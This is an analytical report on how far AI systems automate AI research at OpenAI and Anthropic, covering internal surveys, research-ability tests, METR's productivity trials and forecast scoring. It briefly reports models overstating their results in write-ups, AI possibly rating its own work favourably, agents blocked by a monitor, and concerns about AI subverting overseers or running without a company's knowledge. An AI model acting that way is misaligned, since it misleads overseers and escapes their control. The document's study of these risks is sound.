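- Of 28 researchers, 27 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, which is roughly the comparison behind OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.
- Asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, OpenAI's staff gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. A lab with an automated coder would give up all its software engineers.

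OpenAI's AI has passed the threshold by the first measure but is some way short of it by the second. The second comparison is loose, because the teams include researchers as well as engineers, and because a team can survive many losses for three months but not for three years.

Agents are also much better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI found that they succeeded without help in 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but in only 35% of jobs launching them and 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the improvement since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. If researchers stop giving agents tasks that agents do badly, the success rate rises even though the agents are no better. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes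 that take people a lot of time to correct.

Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This is one of the more convincing signs of change because nobody set up attendance as a measurement, and researchers had little reason to stay away just to exaggerate it.

### Anthropic's 26% and 90%

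Anthropic published a prototype "R&D Automation Index" in September 2026. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it, and tests and deploys the solution without any human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

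Anthropic produced these figures by having its own models rate the work described in Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company itself mentioned the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Outsiders can't see the records, so they can't check whether Claude rates itself too favorably.

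Even with perfect ratings, the index would miss some important work. For example, two researchers may decide over lunch to abandon a project and leave no record of it. The percentage of work led by AI also depends on how you weight each task. If launching a hundred routine tests counts for more than deciding to run them, AI could be rated as leading most of the work while people still make all the research decisions.

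The figure for code is simpler but less useful. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In June, Anthropic had given a smaller multiple, eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025, and conceded that even this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", R&D World reported. In August, midway through that third quarter, the company's risk report described research as significantly faster with AI but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The amount of code therefore seems a very poor guide to research progress.

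Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and comparing Claude's choice of next step with the human's. Claude's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, a result that The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also covers. This test comes closer to measuring research taste than any count of code or agents. But researchers are most likely to choose badly at difficult moments, which would make Claude look better than it would over an ordinary week.

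Individual success stories need even more caution. METR (2026) points out that reports of AI's contributions to research favour successes, so it is hard to generalise from them. At Anthropic, some staff credited Mythos Preview with making major research contributions on its own in their first weeks of using it. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than staff had first thought, or different.

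A lab can let outsiders check some of this without publishing it. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied results from its monitoring for signs of faster research, its list of staff survey questions, details of the follow-up with participants, and a version of its risk report that included five passages it had redacted for the public. METR still saw only what Anthropic chose to provide, but a reviewer who can ask for the survey questions is much harder to mislead.

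Outsiders can also check whether AI is speeding up publicly recorded progress. In August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected the history of record results on seven optimisation problems, including training a small language model quickly, compressing text and playing chess. None showed a clear acceleration, even though AI had contributed to the records in two of them. A frontier lab's methods could be improving quickly even if these records aren't, since the lab has more chips and doesn't publish its best ideas. Still, wide use of an automated researcher should eventually make such records improve faster.

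### Three tests of research ability

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside companies, not public benchmarks, can reveal how much AI speeds up AI development. That is right, but a test can still show whether a model has the abilities that an automated researcher needs. In 2026, three groups tried to measure abilities beyond coding.

**Choosing experiments.** Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated the choice of experiments from the work of running them. Their test has eight tasks, such as selecting training data or tuning a model to resist hostile prompts, and goes like this:

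1. The model under test, called the Researcher, gets a problem and a way to score solutions. It describes an experiment in words but can't run any code.
2. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on one high-end chip and reports the results.
3. The Researcher reads the report and designs the next experiment. It continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time, or until 120 hours have gone by.

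Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to play the Researcher without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a final score and the model passed that score after 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 40/20, or 2. If the model's final score was lower than the expert's, Jaffe and Sherburn use the time the expert took to pass the model's score. If that was ten hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

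Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours of chip time to get as far as the best expert got in 40. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

Measured by their final scores after the full 40 hours, models have improved less dramatically, doubling every 14.6 months with no recent acceleration. The time they need to match an expert's result has fallen quickly, but their ability to go beyond it has improved slowly. Another weakness is that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run, and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

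Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. Many combined published techniques, and some altered one, but none included a component new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent anything either, which weakens this as evidence against the models. Perhaps 40 hours with a single chip is too little for anyone to invent much.

**Inventing a method.** Epoch AI gave two models a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). They had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models got further without fully solving the problem, but they already knew about the human method,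 so their results are hard to interpret. Every new model will be trained on more of the recent literature, so testers will keep needing new, unpublished discoveries.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw something similar when it had AI agents work on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It cut off their internet access so that they couldn't copy earlier entries. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones.

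**Answering an open question.** In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agent had six days on each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for chips and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

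The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' main problem was giving up on good ideas too early. They began with hypotheses much like the human authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the first results were poor. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". The agents' AI reviewers found many of the faults that the humans later found, but through about fifteen rounds of revision the agents mostly responded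 by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and already had their own answers in mind. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. This matters little for these two papers, which were not near the borderline. It matters more for the AI-written paper that passed review at a workshop, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the one that got in.

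### Why the results differ

| Test | What the AI starts with | What it has to supply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | A problem and a quick, reliable score | Experiments | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
| Epoch AI | A goal that human researchers had reached | A new method | 2% and 15% of the human gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | A question | A method, evidence and a convincing answer | Two rejections |

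Newer models explain part of the difference, since Opus 5.5 came out after the tests by Kirgis and colleagues. But Opus 4.8, the model whose papers the authors rejected, had a multiplier of 0.84 on Jaffe and Sherburn's test, slightly below the best human experts. The same model was close to expert level at choosing experiments and far below it at producing research that experts would accept.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, people have already picked a problem worth solving and decided what counts as progress. A bad experiment wastes only an hour or two, and the agent soon sees the mistake in its score. The agents that wrote papers had to decide for themselves whether a failed experiment meant the idea was wrong or the experiment was too small, which is often the hardest decision in research. Jaffe and Sherburn found some direct evidence that having a scoring method matters. When they withheld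 it on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

Which test is most like a frontier lab's work depends on how much of that work is open-ended, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If labs improve their models mainly by making thousands of small adjustments and measuring each one, AI could take over most of their progress without ever writing a decent paper. If they depend on an occasional new method, the failures in the other two tests matter more. The accounts of GPT-6 Astra suggest that new methods do matter, because its makers could name central ideas and credited people with them. However, those ideas may account for only a small part of the model's improvement.

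### Other things to measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics in March 2026, on the grounds that no single number tracks automation well. Some are familiar, such as test results and staff surveys. Others would follow the organisation instead of the model:

- how researchers divide their time
- how many researchers a lab employs
- how a lab divides its compute between different uses
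- what share of research spending goes on capital, such as chips, and not on people
- how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions
- what AI systems have permission to do without asking
- how often AI systems try to subvert the people overseeing them

Outsiders could estimate headcount and the use of compute from public sources. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the more sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

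The capital share shows why they want several metrics together. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay. Jaffe and Sherburn valued an expert's time at $119 an hour, or $952 for eight hours. On those figures, agents account for 72% of the combined cost of a researcher and their agents. That is weak evidence that OpenAI has mostly replaced its people, because it doesn't pay its own retail prices and probably pays its researchers far more than $119 an hour. The capital share would also rise if labs bought more chips for the same human-designed experiments.

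The most informative signs of an automated researcher would be how a lab's researchers spend their time, who makes its decisions, and what its agents are allowed to do. The share of code that agents write is less informative, because they could write all of it without any change in who approves large training runs. If researchers stopped spending their weeks choosing experiments and agents were allowed to start expensive ones, that would be strong evidence, even if the lab published no test results.

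Anthropic has started to publish a few figures of this kind. About 30,000 agents worked on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and a monitoring system blocked roughly one in 47,000 of their decisions, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The blocking rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many bad decisions the monitor missed.

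### Late 2026 against the five conditions

The evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic meets some of the resolution criteria for an automated AI researcher, but not all of them.

| Condition | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A frontier lab uses the system in its own work | Met |
| It does more than half of the research work, by 2024's mix of tasks | Uncertain |
| It chooses the experiments, and its choices normally stand | Not met |
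| Humans don't direct it step by step | Met for some work |
| The arrangement has lasted a month at a cost the lab will keep paying | Met for the agents now in use |

Anthropic's 26% understates how close the second condition is to being met. Claude led 1% of the work in March and 26% in August, and an S-shaped curve through those two points passes 50% in mid-October. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the remaining work is probably harder to automate, but the share could plausibly be above half by now.

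Measuring AI's share of the work against the 2024 mix of tasks makes a high share easier to reach. As AI takes over routine work, people spend more of their time on what it can't do, so a survey of their current work will understate how much of their old job AI now does. If writing code took half of a researcher's week in 2024 and AI now writes 90% of the code, that alone covers 45% of the old job. But people still closely direct the agents that write much of that code, so a judge would have to decide whether the AI or the person was doing the work.

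The third condition is clearly not met. OpenAI says that people decide which ideas to pursue. Its researchers still think they do this better than their agents, although one told the company they had "no confidence" that this would last. Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest that models could already choose many of the smaller experiments once someone has set the problem and decided how to score results. A lab that let them do so would meet part of this condition without a better model, which is a reason to watch what labs permit as well as what their models can do.

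An unreleased model could be further along, since these disclosures cover work only up to October. But METR's November study of Anthropic, which included some unreleased models, found that the most important stages of training still depended on people.

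## What AI contributed to AI research in mid-2025

In the summer of 2025 AI helped the leading labs with programming, but no lab came close to having an automated AI researcher. The evidence for this is fairly good. Anthropic in May and OpenAI in August tested their best models on AI research and published the results in system cards, which labs release with new models to describe their abilities and risks. METR also ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI helped experienced programmers.

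### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had four of its technical staff try Claude Opus 4 on their own research tasks for more than two hours, then asked them whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. All four said no. Four people is a tiny sample, but if half of Anthropic's researchers had thought it could, four picked at random would all have said no only one time in 16.

Anthropic also set the model a series of tests, most of which had a score to reach.

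| Task | Opus 4 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fix real software bugs that take a person over an hour | 16.6 of 42, on average | More than 21 |
| Remove near-duplicate lines from a large file | 33% of attempts succeeded | 20% |
| Speed up low-level code | 73 times as fast, in the best run | 4 to 100 times, depending on the version |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 3 times as fast | 4 times |
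| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | Passed 64% of basic tests, 9% of advanced ones | 90% |
| Small research projects | 0.355 | 0.6 |

The last row is the most relevant, because Anthropic based those projects partly on smaller versions of work its researchers had done. Opus 4 scored lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which got 0.440, and Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had tuned the instructions for the older model. But Opus 4 would have needed a score 69% higher to reach the threshold. It did best at speeding up low-level code, where it could measure each attempt and try again.

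### GPT-5

GPT-5 came out on 7 August, a week after the deadline. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it did modestly better than earlier models on the company's tests of AI self-improvement but did not reach the "High" level.

One of those tests used 20 problems from OpenAI's own research, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day and taken a team more than a day to solve. The model received the code, logs and experiment data and had to explain what had gone wrong. GPT-5 scored highest of the models OpenAI tested, at 2%, which means it solved fewer than one of the 20 problems on average.

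OpenAI told developers at the launch that the same model fixed 74.9% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. That test gives the model a description of each bug. OpenAI's own problems might start from a training run that was going worse than expected for unknown reasons. Many junior researchers would fail most of those problems too, so the 2% score is a poor measure of GPT-5's value as an assistant. But a system doing most of a lab's research would constantly run into such problems and have to solve them.

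METR evaluated GPT-5 for three weeks and concluded that it was unlikely to make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The speed-up could still have been large, so the trial METR had just finished is better evidence of how much AI was helping.

### METR's randomised trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for five years on average. The trial ran from February to June 2025 and worked like this:

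1. Developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI.
2. The equivalent of a coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. If so, they could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
3. They usually recorded their screens, and reported how long they had spent, including time on changes that other developers requested in review. METR paid them $150 an hour.
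4. METR compared the times for the two groups of tasks, adjusting for how hard the developers had expected each task to be.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Without adjusting for task difficulty, the difference was larger, at 34%, because the AI group happened to include slightly harder tasks.

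| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| METR's measurement | 19% more |

The developers were wrong about whether AI was saving them time, but they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their predictions and the actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

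METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output, and 4% waiting for it.

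With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so a study that counted lines instead of time would have found a large gain. An earlier trial that measured time, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), found that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster, though with a wide margin of error. The engineers all worked on a task chosen for the study, where years of experience with a particular project would help less.

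### What the trial says about lab researchers

Engineers at frontier labs also work on large codebases they know well, and rely on things nobody has written down. But they may have newer models and better tools, and research often needs short, new programs, where Becker and colleagues thought AI might help much more. So we can't tell from the trial whether AI slowed the labs down. The trial also didn't test whether AI could choose experiments, or how well it worked alone. In separate early evaluations, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted tasks like those in the trial. They often got the main part right but left out documentation or important tests.

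METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers". The first conclusion matters because labs rely heavily on their own employees' estimates of speedup.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They used Claude in 59% of their daily work and thought it made them 50% more productive, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier, according to *Anthropic Study* (2025), a news summary. The developers METR studied believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when they were actually 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size at Anthropic would account for the entire 50% gain. Anthropic's staff may well have judged better, since they used the tools so much, but nobody checked their estimates against measured times.

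Their answers about delegation are more useful. They said they could fully hand over only 0% to 20% of their work, while an automated researcher would have to take on more than half. They also worked at one of the companies most likely to have such a system. Of the work Claude helped with, 27% was work they would otherwise have skipped, such as documentation and exploratory work. AI probably contributed a lot of code and some useful extra work that summer, under close supervision.

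### The follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

METR thinks the real gains were larger, because the developers who benefited most from AI were the hardest to study. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand, and another completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably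 made recruitment harder. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

So AI probably sped up these developers in late 2025, but METR couldn't measure by how much. People's reluctance to work without AI is evidence that it had become more useful, though they might also have liked it because it made work easier. An automated researcher would be a far bigger change than any effect in either trial.

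### Gold medals in mathematics

The most impressive AI results of July 2025 were in mathematics. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI didn't officially enter, but announced the same score for an experimental model under the same time limits, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold.

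This was a big improvement in a year. Luong and Lockhart (2025) recalled in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's 2024 systems had scored 28 points, needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language, and taken two to three days. The 2025 model read the problems in English and finished within the contest's four-and-a-half-hour limit. Both companies' models were general-purpose, so the result was better evidence of broad reasoning ability than earlier victories at Go or poker.

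The Olympiad medals still weren't evidence that the models could do AI research. Contestants get about 90 minutes per problem. The problems are chosen for them, and they know each has a solution that a strong high-school student can find in time. A researcher often doesn't know whether an idea can work, and may need days of experiments to tell a real gain from noise. Google had also trained its model on additional mathematical data, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems. No such collection exists for the problems a lab will meet in training its next model. Less than three weeks after the medals, GPT-5 scored 2% on OpenAI's research problems.

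### What the labs released afterwards

If labs waited no longer than usual to release their models, the models they were using on 31 July 2025 should have been public by the end of February 2026.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. METR estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, only slightly longer than GPT-5's and in line with the existing trend. METR then extended the trend at an aggressive rate, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had similar abilities 60 days before the release, and got a horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026. It thought even a system at that level was unlikely to make AI research ten times as fast.

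Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, also from November, came closer to an entry-level researcher. It scored 0.604 on the small research projects, just above the 0.6 mark that Opus 4 had fallen far short of, and passed 69% of the compiler's advanced tests. Anthropic again surveyed its staff, this time 18 people recruited mainly from its heaviest Claude Code users. Their median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity. Two called it nearly a complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats, but none thought it had crossed the threshold. They complained that it did well on clearly specified tasks but didn't grasp the wider goal as a human colleague would.

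Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By then, most of the company's tests had become too easy to show what a model could not do, and METR noted that Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. That is weak evidence about Opus 4.6, but nothing released in the seven months before it suggests that a much better system already existed in mid-2025.

There was no such release, which lowers the March 2025 forecast of 0.7%. The forecast falls to about 0.14% if a lab with an automated researcher had an 80% chance of releasing something comparable by February, and to 0.5% if the chance was 30%.

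In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. This also suggests that it had no automated researcher in July 2025, since a company that had one would probably not need another year to build a less capable system.

### Could a lab have hidden one?

A lab could have kept its best system secret while telling the public about modest goals. OpenAI did have an unreleased model in July 2025, the one that reached the gold-medal score, and Altman said the company would not release it for "many months". But OpenAI was still eager to publicize the model's result, which it announced on 19 July, before Google announced its own.

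Hiding an automated researcher would also have meant hiding what it produced, because the lab's models should have started improving unusually fast within a few months. Ryan Greenblatt had thought such progress quite plausible in 2025, but he hadn't seen it by August, and he forecast later dates in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The best evidence for a hidden system is METR's later finding that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 onwards, roughly when a secret researcher from July might have begun to speed up progress. However, METR also found in November 2026 that the most important stages of training still depended on people. Gradually improving assistants explain the faster progress without assuming a secret system that still couldn't do those stages 15 months later.

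The lab would have had to mislead outsiders as well. Before METR published its conclusions about GPT-5, OpenAI assured it that OpenAI knew of no internal tools that drastically improved the model's performance and had no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) said these assurances increased METR's confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. But the assurances were about GPT-5, so OpenAI could have kept quiet about a separate system without saying anything false.

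That would have been much harder in 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on risks from AI agents. It worried that agents might be able to start running on a small scale without their company's knowledge. An automated researcher at work since July 2025 would have been a much bigger finding. In June 2026 Anthropic also wrote "We are not there yet" about AI that could design and develop its own successor. This evidence doesn't cover every company, but a lab outside these four would have needed an enormous lead over better-funded rivals and then not taken advantage of it.

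### The verdicts

| Target | Reached by 31 July 2025? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern | No, but arguable | OpenAI still had it as a goal in October |
| Superhuman coder | No | Opus 4 fixed fewer than half of the harder bugs |
| Automated coder | No | Anthropic's staff could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work |
| OpenAI "High" | No | OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5 |
| OpenAI "Critical" | No | GPT-5 scored 2% on OpenAI's research problems |
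| Anthropic's entry-level researcher | No | All four staff said no, and Opus 4 scored 0.355 against a threshold of 0.6 |
| Anthropic's doubled progress (2026 definition) | Almost certainly not | Faster progress at Anthropic dates from October 2025 |
| Full automated researcher | No | People still chose the experiments and directed most of the work |
| AGI | No | It would have been able to do AI research |

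Whether GPT-5 qualified as a research intern is arguable, because OpenAI's definition includes some tasks of several days but sets no success rate. METR estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks that take humans 2 hours 17 minutes with 50% success, and 26-minute tasks with 80% success. A curve through those two points gives it about a one-in-eight chance of completing a task of three working days. That rate could satisfy OpenAI's definition, though few labs would keep a human intern who succeeded so rarely.

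## Scoring near-term forecasts and correcting the next one

No lab had an automated AI researcher by 31 July 2025, so anyone who gave that event a probability can now score their forecast. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

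One forecaster might have given the system a 2% chance, while another might have given it 30%. In early 2024, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance to AGI by the end of 2025.

| | 2% forecast | 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No system by the deadline (what happened) | 0.02² = 0.0004 | 0.30² = 0.09 |
| A system by the deadline | 0.98² = 0.96 | 0.70² = 0.49 |

The first forecaster's score is 225 times lower, but that ratio greatly exaggerates the difference between them because both penalties are small. The probabilities they gave to what happened, 98% and 70%, better show how much the miss should change your trust in each. The first is 1.4 times the second, so if you had thought each forecaster equally likely to have the better view of AI, you would now give the first a 58% chance. Had the system arrived, the second forecaster's probability for that outcome would have been 15 times the first's.

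Nine independent misses like this would raise the factor from 1.4 to about 20. But missed deadlines for the same system are not independent, because whatever kept it from existing in July 2025 probably still did in December. Telling good forecasters from lucky ones therefore takes many questions about different things.

The squaring in the Brier score keeps forecasters honest. If you believe an event has probability *q* and you report *p*, your expected score is:

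*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

This is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so you do best by reporting what you believe. Without the squares, someone who believed 30% would do best by reporting 0%.

### Forecasts of test scores and revenue

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave the same questions to 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they spent four months making forecasts, debating them in teams and revising them. They finished on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

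So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers. Four of these concerned AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
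| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84. These look about equally bad, even though the experts had given the gold medal nearly four times the probability, because the Brier score barely distinguishes between low probabilities. Multiplying the probability ratios across all four rows gives a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour, but the evidence for them is far weaker than that because language models improved at all four tasks for much the same reasons.

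Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither was cautious about technology in general. Both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and expected at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as actually was. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat that rule either.

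A more bullish group did better. The AI Digest surveyed 421 people for their 2025 forecasts, most of them found through its monthly AI newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. This group seemed especially likely to overestimate a year of AI progress. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

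| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
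| Americans who call computers and technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(The first two figures and the one for FrontierMath include OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while the survey was getting under way. Some people answered using lower figures.)

The forecasts were almost exactly right about two of the tests, too low on two and too high on one. The revenue forecast was far too low, partly because the survey gave an OpenAI figure that was four months old. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Even from the correct starting total of $6.4 billion, that would have produced at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

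The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median respondent put the chance of a rise at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3, or 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions prove little, but the group was clearly better at extrapolating test scores than at predicting their consequences.

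Forecasts for 2026 fell further behind actual progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. In March 2025 he had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. That August he joined a panel of forecasters and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had $100 billion by July.

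Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores climb. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

AI progressed faster in mathematics than most forecasters expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026.

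Some exceptions suggest that forecasters did not need to be bolder about everything. Todd's median forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

### Two detailed scenarios

The scenario *AI 2027* includes dozens of predictions about developments before its superhuman coder arrives, so the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, could check it long before 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimates a "pace" for each measurable prediction. If the scenario predicted that a quantity would reach some level in six months and it took eight, the pace was 6/8, or 75%.

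The overall pace was about 65%. Some of the separate results were:

- **SWE-bench Verified.** The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, so AI made 2.5 of the expected 13 points.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, against a forecast of $18 billion.
- **Company value.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario had a leading lab reaching that value.
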